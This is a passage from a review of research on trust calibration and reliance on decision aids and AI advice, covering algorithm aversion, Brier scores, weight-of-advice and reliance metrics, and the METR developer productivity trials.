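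Feedback based on the lens model improved both performance and calibration in the aircraft-identification experiment of *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*. This was a better result than in the camouflage studies, where explanation raised trust whether or not it was warranted. The tasks differed, but a likely reason is that lens-model feedback can show how good an aid is as well as how it works. Whoever prepares the feedback still needs the true answers for a set of past cases to calculate G and Rₑ. The user can then benefit from those answers without waiting to learn the outcome of each new case.

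### When the aid's reliability changes

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, did not tell participants the correct answers or how the aid worked. Online participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, split 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers analysed data from 80 people, after removing those whose first answers were little better than guesses.

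Reported trust did not change significantly in either group. Reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant alone. Participants had a clue to the aid's accuracy in how often it agreed with their first answers. Someone who is right on 70% of trials would agree with the aid about 25 times in 50 when it was least accurate and 35 times when it was most accurate.

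But the adjustment was small. Reliance changed by an estimated two or three percentage points per step, or 10 to 15 points over the whole range. If that participant had known the aid's reliability, she should have almost always kept her own answer when the aid was no better than chance, and always switched when it was perfect.

In a similar experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, participants did not give their own answer before seeing the aid's advice, and trust fell even among those whose aid was improving. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may change how people see the advice in relation to their own performance.

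Giving people the correct answers did not solve the problem either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used the same kind of images with 80 participants, who learned the correct answer after every trial. The researchers expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it stayed steady in both groups and was higher throughout among people who had started with the perfect aid. In the picture-recognition experiment, people did trust better aids more than worse ones, but each aid's reliability was fixed, so they never had to abandon an accurate first impression.

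Holland and Neyedli did not measure reliance directly. They inferred it from participants' accuracy, which rose and fell with the aid's reliability. But accuracy would do this even if people never adjusted their reliance. Suppose that a person's own answers are right with probability u and the aid's with probability r, that their errors are independent, and that she takes the aid's answer on a randomly chosen share s of trials. Her accuracy is then:

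accuracy = (1 − s)u + sr

If u is 0.7 and s is 0.4, her accuracy rises from 62% to 82% as the aid's reliability rises from 50% to 100%, although she relies on it equally throughout. With the 50% reliable aid, she would have done better to ignore it, since her accuracy alone is 70%.

The formula does support another of Holland and Neyedli's inferences. Accuracy followed the aid's reliability more closely among people who had started with the perfect aid, as it would with a larger s. Their good first impression may have led them to rely on the aid more for the rest of the experiment, even as the feedback showed it getting worse.

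## Forecasts and selection formulas: outcomes that come late and prove little

A forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, whereas with a target-identification aid the soldier is already either in the picture or not, even if nobody tells the user which. An admissions officer who uses a formula to predict how applicants will do must wait years for the results, and each result is weak evidence about the formula.

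### Testing a probability forecast

A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster said that outcome was impossible, but a long record of forecasts can be tested. Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If her probabilities are right and the days are independent, it should rain on about 70 of them, with roughly a 95% chance that the number falls between 61 and 79. If it rained on only 50, she is almost certainly overstating the chance of rain.

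Forecasters also call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies "calibration". In this sense it is a property of the forecasts and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance every day is well calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

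The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, define it as:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − dᵢ)²

- N is the number of forecasts.
- fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave in case i.
- dᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster says f, her expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term comes from her own error and the second from the unpredictability of the weather. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The weather accounts for 0.21 of both scores, so a few outcomes can't show who is better.

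### How many cases it takes

The arithmetic is simpler when advice is either right or wrong. Suppose a user wants to know whether an adviser is right 80% of the time or only 70%. She uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, so she has a one in twenty chance of wrongly rejecting the 70% figure if it is true. She also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the better adviser. The number of cases she must check is:

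n = [1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 153

Over 153 cases, the weaker adviser should be right about 107 times and the better one about 122 times. A user who can check only one recommendation in ten needs about 1,530 recommendations to get 153 she can check. A manager who consults a formula for two hires a month would take more than six years to reach 153 hires and almost 64 years to reach 1,530.

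This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. A formula that forecasts sales for fifty shops may be wrong about all of them in the same recession, and the user would then learn little more from the fifty than from one. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between results within groups of ten cases multiplies the number she needs by about 1.9, to 291. The checked cases must also be a fair sample. If she checks only the recommendations that look odd, she will probably overestimate the error rate.

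If she must follow someone before she has this much evidence, she can follow whoever has the better record so far. But she should expect that record to mislead her quite often.

### Formulas that professionals leave alone

Many professionals never use a formula long enough to build such a record. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that accurately estimated the risk of acute heart disease among emergency patients. When its use was optional, doctors in the same emergency room used it for only 2.8% of patients. In another study that Sieck and Arkes cite, 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a formula for rating bonds. In one survey, 96% of American emergency doctors knew a simple rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

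*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey, published in 2003, of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors. This doesn't prove that the algorithms caused the difference, since well-run firms might both forecast better and adopt algorithms sooner.

People may neglect formulas partly because the benefit is visible only in the statistics. Suppose a formula is right for 87% of patients and a doctor working alone is right for 74%. The formula would give 13 more correct diagnoses per hundred patients, but the doctor can't tell whether the patient in front of her is one of those it would help.

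### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people reject a good model because they have seen it make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' details, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect and success at work. A statistical model predicted the same rankings from the same information.

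One group made 15 practice predictions, and after each they saw their own prediction, the model's and the true result. Another group saw only the model's predictions and the results, a third saw only their own predictions and the results, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own predictions or the model's for all ten new applicants. They earned a dollar for each chosen prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

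Participants who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers found the same pattern in other studies, including two online ones in which 410 and 1,036 participants predicted the ranks of US states. Because the model outperformed the humans in all five studies, people who rejected it could expect to earn less.

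Fifteen predictions are far too few to measure a model's accuracy well, though a participant who had expected near-perfect predictions was right to think less of the model. But the same results showed that the task was hard, so she should have thought less of her own predictions too. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

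### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some learned that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. The advice was also very good, since the person weighed 164 pounds.

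People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore end up at 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

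The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither the participants in the weight experiment nor Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that those control groups chose the model more often than the human. So in both papers, people began with a favourable view of algorithms, and Dietvorst and colleagues showed that seeing the model make mistakes can spoil that view.

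The weight experiment compared an algorithm's advice with other people's. In a later experiment with 403 people, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice still ends up closer to her first guess than to the advice, so if she had to choose one or the other for ten rounds, she might well choose her own estimates.

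Expertise can make people even less willing to rely on algorithms and formulas. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it. Sieck and Arkes describe a similar result from 1986, when participants tried to pick baseball's most valuable player in each of 19 seasons. All of them had a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time, but those who knew more about baseball used it less and did worse, while being more confident.

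However, seeing errors doesn't always make people reject automated advice. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it err.

### 120 jurors with the answers

If people reject a formula because they overrate themselves, the obvious remedy is to show them the results. Sieck and Arkes tried this in three experiments. Participants imagined they were lawyers and predicted whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants knew their age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and opinion of premarital sex.

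An equation that used the same five facts had correctly classified 77% of the respondents used to build it and about 74% of new ones. Participants with access to the equation knew the 77% figure and knew that accuracy might be slightly lower for new jurors. They could click a button to see its prediction for any juror.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors for practice and then 60 more as a test. Half the students were told the correct answer after each practice juror, but this made no significant difference to how they did on the test. Those with access to the equation looked at it for 30% of the jurors if they had received feedback and 43% if they hadn't, a gap that could be due to chance. Both groups were right 65% of the time, but their average confidence was about 76%. They would have done better using only the juror's opinion of premarital sex, which gave the right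 answer 70% of the time.

The feedback failed even though it covered enough cases. Students who had feedback but no equation were right 62% of the time. By the standards used earlier, someone with that accuracy needs about 112 checked cases to show that they are less accurate than an adviser who is right 74% of the time, and the students had 120. But nobody had asked the students to keep count, which they had to do themselves.

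Students could have learned even faster from the cases where they and the equation disagreed, because exactly one of the two had to be right. When students went against the equation, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Afterwards, those who had received feedback estimated that they had been right in 49% of these cases, which was still far too high but closer than the 61% estimated by those who hadn't. Students disagreed with the equation on about one juror in five, which would be 24 of the 120 practice jurors. If they looked at the equation as rarely during practice as they did in the test, they would have seen only about seven of these disagreements.

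Seeing outcomes can even make people less likely to follow a good rule. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, describe another experiment from 1986, in which participants guessed from three grades whether a student had made the honours list. A simple rule was right 70% of the time, and the researchers told some participants that most people couldn't beat it. Most participants still departed from the rule and did worse than it, and they did so more when they received feedback.

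If a rule is right 70% of the time and someone overrules it in three cases out of ten, without being able to tell which ones it will get wrong, her accuracy falls to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Overruling it is tempting because each error looks like one that a clever person could have spotted.

### A summary that students had to work through

Sieck and Arkes' second experiment had 148 paid participants, who all learned the correct answers during practice. After every 40 jurors, some also had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. After practice, some saw a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, overall and separately for when they agreed and disagreed with the equation. Neither method reduced overconfidence in the test. The repeated question raised the share of jurors for whom people looked at the equation from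 about 28% to 44%, perhaps because they had become used to looking at it.

The third experiment worked better. Its 75 students received no answers during practice. Half of them then saw a graph of their confidence and accuracy, and had to recall both figures and work out how far they should raise or lower their confidence. The equation became available only after this. The students who had seen the graph looked at the equation for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% in the control group, and their choices matched its predictions 87% of the time, compared with 78%. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 64%, and their overconfidence fell from 10 percentage points to 6.

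The feedback that changed students' reliance on the equation told them only how good they were themselves, and the researchers gave them the equation's accuracy separately. This supports Sieck and Arkes' view that overconfidence is one reason people neglect formulas. Another explanation is that students who had just spent several minutes thinking about their own overconfidence took the equation as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Either way, students would still have done better by following the equation every time.

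### Hiring managers and a formula

The same remedy had no clear effect on people who hire for a living. In *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 working people with at least two years' hiring experience. Each compared 20 pairs of imaginary candidates, predicted how well both would perform, and hired one. Participants had a formula that weighted a cognitive ability test at 50%, conscientiousness at 40% and an unstructured interview at 10%. The screen showed the weighted scores, so they only had to add them up.

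After each decision, participants learned how far their own predictions had missed, how far the formula's had missed, both, or neither. Neither kind of feedback, alone or combined with the other, significantly affected how often people hired the candidate the formula favoured or how closely their predictions matched the formula's. Over the 20 decisions, the predictions of people who got no feedback on their own moved slightly away from the formula's, while other people's didn't, but the researchers call the effects near zero.

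Each round of feedback must have been hard to interpret. The researchers generated candidates' performance from the formula's own weights plus random error, so the formula was the right one to use, but its predictions were still off. In their sample screen, the participant's prediction is slightly closer than the formula's for one candidate (off by 6 percentage points rather than 6.9) and much worse for the other (off by 47 rather than 22.1). To learn that the formula is generally better, she would have to remember such figures over many rounds.

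The study also measured reliance rather weakly, by how often participants agreed with the formula. Someone who always hired the candidate with the higher cognitive score would often agree with the formula without using it. Participants' trust in the formula, which they rated before they started, had practically no relation to how often they agreed with it. Trust may not have affected how much they used the formula, but agreement may also have been a poor measure of use.

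### Predicting second dates

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback with explanations. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimates and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the system's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revised estimate what the couple had actually done.

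Feedback raised the weight people gave to the system's estimates by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller and unreliable effects on that weight. Accuracy improved much less than reliance did. Feedback significantly reduced errors in the first experiment but not in the second, and explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy in either.

Seeing outcomes made people rely on an algorithm more in the dating experiments but less in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. The kind of outcome may explain the difference. The AI system in the dating experiments predicted whether a couple would want a second date and was right for about 79% of couples, so most results would have looked like successes. A model that predicts a student's exact percentile is off by at least a little almost every time. People in the dating experiments could also adjust each estimate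 separately, without handing over the whole task.

Feedback also made people's responses more extreme. The share of estimates that moved past the system's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Participants tended to give the system's next estimate less weight after following it had made their own estimate worse. This is usually an overreaction, because one bad result is weak evidence about the next couple.

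Ahn and colleagues argue that these extreme responses held accuracy back. The argument is convincing for people who moved away from the system's estimate, but less so for those who moved past it. In the study's data, errors kept shrinking until people moved about twice the distance between their first estimate and the system's. The main measure, absolute error, rewards exaggeration. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, an estimate of 70% has an expected error of 42 percentage points, while an estimate of 100% has an expected error of 30. Under the Brier score, 70% would be the best answer.

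### Learning when to ask

In all these tasks, a participant could do well by following the algorithm every time. Liang and colleagues instead gave students a task in which they should follow it only sometimes. The students judged whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right, with help from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time. When many dots moved together, students answered correctly about 95% of the time and didn't need the algorithm. When very few moved together, they did only slightly better than chance.

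In the second of three experiments, 162 students could request the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting a second. They did so on about 8% of easy trials. On hard trials, students who had practised only on easy dots asked for help 30% of the time, while those who had also practised on 80 hard trials, and seen their score, asked 40% of the time. The extra practice showed them how bad they were at the task without making them better at it. Eighty trials were enough for this, because someone who is right 52% of the time needs only about 54 checked cases to learn that she is worse than an algorithm that is right 70% of the time.

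During the test, some students also received a summary of their accuracy after each block of trials. The summaries had no overall effect on how often students asked for help, but among students who hadn't practised on hard dots, those who received them asked less often. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students may have used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

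In the third experiment, everyone practised on hard dots, and the summaries showed the algorithm's accuracy beside the student's own. Some students were also told that the best strategy was to use the algorithm on every hard trial. These students asked for help on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Requests on hard trials rose during the experiment, but because everyone saw the accuracy comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the rise the comparison caused.

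### Feedback from cases that are already settled

Feedback most clearly improved reliance when people learned their own accuracy over many cases, and then the aid's accuracy, before deciding whether to use it. Practice on hard dots worked this way, as did the graph that Sieck and Arkes' students had to work through. The total matters because people are bad at keeping count, and seeing one outcome at a time can lead them to react to luck. But a total isn't enough if people don't use it to compare themselves with the aid, as the failed graph in the juror experiments and the summaries in the dot experiment showed.

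This kind of feedback is also practical when outcomes come late. A company can ask its managers to predict the performance of people it hired five years ago, without telling them the results, and then compare their accuracy with the formula's on the same people. The managers would learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take years. The old cases would have to resemble the new ones and could not include any used to build the formula, since those would make it look better than it is. The company would also not know how rejected applicants would have performed.

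## How reliance and its miscalibration are measured

Researchers can ask people how much they trust an aid or watch what they do with it. The two methods can give different results. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students kept checking their aid more carefully after their trust in it had recovered.

### Asking people how much they trust an aid

The easiest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale with only two rating questions, one on whether a person trusts a system and one on whether she is prepared to rely on it. A longer and more popular scale, based on Jian and colleagues' work on words for trust and distrust, has twelve statements, the first five of which express distrust. Sixteen of the 96 trust-calibration studies surveyed in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer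 and Müller, 2023) had used it.

Questionnaire scales can be reliable, in the sense that people answer the different statements consistently, and still be inaccurate.

Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, compared scores on the Jian scale with the known accuracy of a tool that estimates risk. In the study, 324 students looked at radar images of storms and judged whether a flight path would come within 20 nautical miles of dangerous weather in the next 45 minutes. One group saw only the radar images. The other three also saw the tool's risk estimates, which had a Brier score of 0.17, 0.09 or 0.04 depending on the group (lower is better).

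The students trusted the least accurate tool less (4.02 on average) than the middle one (4.57) or the best one (4.58). They trusted the best tool about as much as the middle one, although the best tool's Brier score was less than half as high.

A score on the scale can't show overtrust or distrust without a record of how good the aid is, although Parmar and Thomas interpret high scores as overtrust and low scores as distrust. The students with the best tool trusted it most, on average, but still used it too little. Their confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.14, when they could have scored roughly 0.04 by repeating the tool's estimates.

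The scale may also misstate how much people trust an aid. Parmar and Thomas cite earlier reports that its answers skew positive, although they did not find this in their own data. If a scale raises everyone's answers, researchers can still use it to tell which of two groups trusts an aid more, but not how much either group trusts it. The statements about distrust also fitted the weather tool badly, and many students left them blank.

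Researchers sometimes ask people directly whether their trust is well calibrated. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system each had chosen from those they had used. The survey included a rating of how well their trust matched the system's performance. People who trusted their system more also tended to consider their trust better calibrated. Rehman warns that this self-assessment may differ from actual calibration. Someone who trusts a poor system far too much will probably think her trust is justified.

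Most studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey took the aid's performance into account, typically by giving one group a more reliable aid than another and checking whether the first group trusted its aid more. This tests resolution, because the difference could appear even if both groups trusted their aids far too much.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also be wrong about whether an aid helps them at all. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, found this among programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools on each one.

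Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

The developers had reported the time for each task themselves, so their own records contradicted their impression. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could tell from a single task how much time the tools had added. To notice the difference, a developer would have needed to compare averages over many tasks of varying difficulty.

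The trial shows that people can use an aid for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. The slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it may not apply to people who know their code less well. The trial also doesn't show that the developers accepted bad suggestions. Some may have preferred working with AI even if it took longer.

The tools have improved since then, and the effect has become harder to measure. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

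Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of her time. If she withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only about 17%. The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

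Surveys avoid this difficulty but bring back the original one. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. This gap makes sense if people use AI partly for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

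The answers were moderately consistent with one another, but METR had few ways to check their accuracy. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

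Researchers can measure reliance by recording what people do with advice instead of asking for their impressions. The agreement rate is the share of a person's final answers that match the aid's, including answers the person would have given anyway. The switch rate leaves these out because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

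weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a participant in a sentencing experiment first proposes 24 months in prison, learns that an algorithm recommends 36, and settles on 33. Her weight of advice is (33 − 24) / (36 − 24), or 0.75. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it, above 1 if she moves past it, and negative if she moves away from it.

The measure can give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. If she had started at 35 months and still settled on 33, her weight of advice would be −2, although she had moved by only two months. If she had started at 36, the same as the advice, the formula would divide by zero.

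None of these measures shows whether she was right to rely on the advice. The best weight depends on how accurate both sources are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is:

best weight = (person's average squared error) / (person's average squared error + aid's average squared error)

A weight of 0.75 on the advice is right for someone whose average squared error is three times the aid's, but too high for someone as accurate as the aid, who should weight the advice and their own estimate equally. In sentencing, there may be no correct number of months against which to measure the person's error or the aid's.

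The agreement rate has the same weakness. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* with an aid that is right in seven of ten two-choice decisions and a user who follows it in seven. She gets all ten decisions right if she follows the aid exactly when it is right, but only four if she follows it in all three cases where it is wrong.

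Still, the agreement rate can sometimes rule out good reliance. Someone who follows this aid in fewer than 40% of cases can't match its accuracy, however well she chooses those cases, though someone who follows it in 90% of cases still can. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the minimum rises to 80%, so users can reject at most 20% of its recommendations and still match its accuracy.

### Good and bad changes of mind

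To judge reliance properly, a researcher needs the user's first answer, the aid's advice, the user's final answer and the correct answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) combines these into two measures.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user was first wrong and the aid was right, the share in which she adopted the correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user was first right and the aid was wrong, the share in which she kept her correct answer.

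Like the switch rate, both measures leave out cases in which the user and the aid agreed from the start.

Suppose a user makes 100 two-choice decisions and keeps her answer whenever the aid agrees with it.

| First answer and advice | Cases | User switches | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Agree, both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagree, aid right | 25 | 20 | 20 |
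| Disagree, user right | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 76 |

Her relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.40. Her switch rate is 29/40, or 72.5%, but that figure alone doesn't show that she accepts most of the bad advice as well as most of the good.

She would have been right in 65 cases without the aid, and the aid alone was right in 75. She could have been right in 90 if she had chosen the better answer every time they disagreed. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the user's final accuracy exceeds what either the user or the aid achieves alone, a standard she narrowly meets with 76 correct answers.

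How often people adopt correct advice needs to be read together with how often they resist wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Without explanations, participants adopted correct advice 30% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time when their first answer was right. They therefore accepted wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice, and seem to have mostly kept their first answers whether or not the advice was good. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

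A second group also saw which words had most influenced the AI system. These participants distinguished correct from wrong advice somewhat better, accepting 39% of the correct advice and 31% of the wrong advice. Their final accuracy was still only 56%.

### Switching too often or in the wrong cases

The user in the worked example could have given 14 more correct answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such a loss into the part that comes from following the aid too often or too rarely overall and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases.

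They compare the actual user with an ideal one who has the same information and always makes the best choice between her own first answer and the aid's. Suppose for now that the information in each case is enough to tell which answer is right. The ideal user would then switch in 25 of the 40 disagreements and get 90 decisions right.

Next, they imagine an ideal user who must switch 29 times, as the actual user did. She would switch in all 25 cases where the aid was right and, to reach 29, in four where it was wrong. She would get 86 decisions right (50 + 25 + 11). The four lost answers are the reliance loss, which comes from switching at the wrong rate. The gap between her 86 and the actual user's 76 is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

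Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the most a user could gain from combining the two sources. Always following the aid would give 75 correct answers, so she could gain at most 15. The reliance loss is 4/15 (0.27), and the discrimination loss is 10/15 (0.67).

This division matters for deciding how to help the user, who needs to get better at recognising when the aid is wrong. Telling her only to trust the aid less could lower her score, even though she switches too often. If she cancelled four of her 29 switches at random, she would lose about 2.8 correct answers and gain only about 1.2, because most of her switches were right.

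Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI system's help. People followed the system somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the system.

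In another reanalysis, of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by adding her own judgment. The participants therefore had little chance of beating the system.

The main difficulty is working out what an ideal user could have known. Every hotel review is different, so researchers can't count how often the aid was right about identical reviews. If they treat the collected answers as everything there is to know, the ideal user effectively knows which answer is right each time. Guo and colleagues recognise that this gives an upper limit on the ideal user's score. They also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold. Real users compared with the upper limit can still seem to have ignored clues that didn't exist.

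In the worked example, if the user cannot tell who is right in any of the 40 disagreements, the best policy is to follow the aid every time, which gives 75 correct answers. The user's switch rate of 72.5% is then too low, although it is too high compared with that of an ideal user who can tell when to switch.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating these losses requires the correct answer for every case, and people who use an aid at work rarely have it. An alternative is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Parmar and Thomas did something similar with archived storms, whose later course was on record.

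Planted cases measure reliance fairly only if they resemble real cases and people can't recognise them as planted. The share of wrong advice also matters. Schemmer and colleagues' AI system was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose 16 reviews per participant so that it was right on only half, because they needed enough wrong advice to measure whether people resisted it. In this selection, participants lost very little accuracy by ignoring the system, since its advice was no better than chance.

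In ordinary use, the same behaviour would leave users much further below the accuracy they could reach. Suppose a user is right 55% of the time, her errors are independent of the system's, and she responds to advice as the participants without explanations did. With a system that is right 86% of the time, she would be right about 64% of the time, but she could reach 86% by always following it. This assumes that people respond the same way when wrong advice is rare, which researchers would have to test separately.

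Another substitute for the truth is a panel of experts who judge each case without seeing the aid's advice. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. Their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If the aid is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs, it will disagree with the panel in about 14 cases out of 100, and the panel will be wrong in about ten of those. A researcher who treated the panel's verdict as the truth would count users who followed the aid's correct advice in those ten cases as over-relying.

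Experts with the same training may also make the same mistakes. If the aid learned from decisions by similar experts, it may make those mistakes too, and the panel will then overrate it. Leaving out cases the experts disagree on makes the verdicts more dependable, but it removes many of the hard cases where people most need advice.

A researcher who can wait may eventually learn the real outcomes. She has to record each person's first answer, the aid's recommendation and the person's final answer at the time, because people won't remember them accurately years later. By the time the outcomes are known, the aid may have changed so much that the results apply only to a version nobody uses any more. Waiting doesn't help when the decision itself hides the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

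Researchers can measure how people check advice right away, without needing the correct answers. Becker and colleagues, for instance, labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. But such records don't show whether people took in what they looked at, and some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study did not.

Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. Suppose checking a reference takes ten minutes, 5% of references are wrong, and each wrong one takes an hour to fix later. Skipping the check saves ten minutes and adds an average of three minutes of later work. A researcher therefore needs to know how often the aid is wrong and how much harm its errors do before deciding whether someone checks too little.

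Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and others in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images. Participants could check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and were rewarded for both speed and accuracy. Because the researchers had set the aid's reliability, they could work out how many images a participant should ideally leave to it. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that someone who left too many to the aid might have done so to reduce their work rather than because they trusted it too much.

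### Following people beyond one session

A single session can't show whether people keep using an aid in the same way. Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to see how trust develops. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers in their survey, and about half of the papers only compared separate groups of people.

METR wants to repeat its survey of technical workers. In early 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI doubled the value of their work and expected that multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. A second survey could show whether people report the gains they predicted, but it would still compare one self-report with another.

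Researchers running a long study also need to know how well participants would do without the aid, which may change as participants gain experience or lose practice. Researchers can measure this by withholding the aid in a random sample of cases throughout the study, but this can fail once people depend on the aid. In METR's second trial, one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. These changes might keep more people in the study, but they would make it less like ordinary work.

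Researchers also need to record which version of the aid each person used and how accurate that version was. Otherwise, when a user's switch rate rises, they can't tell whether the user has become careless or has noticed that the aid has improved.

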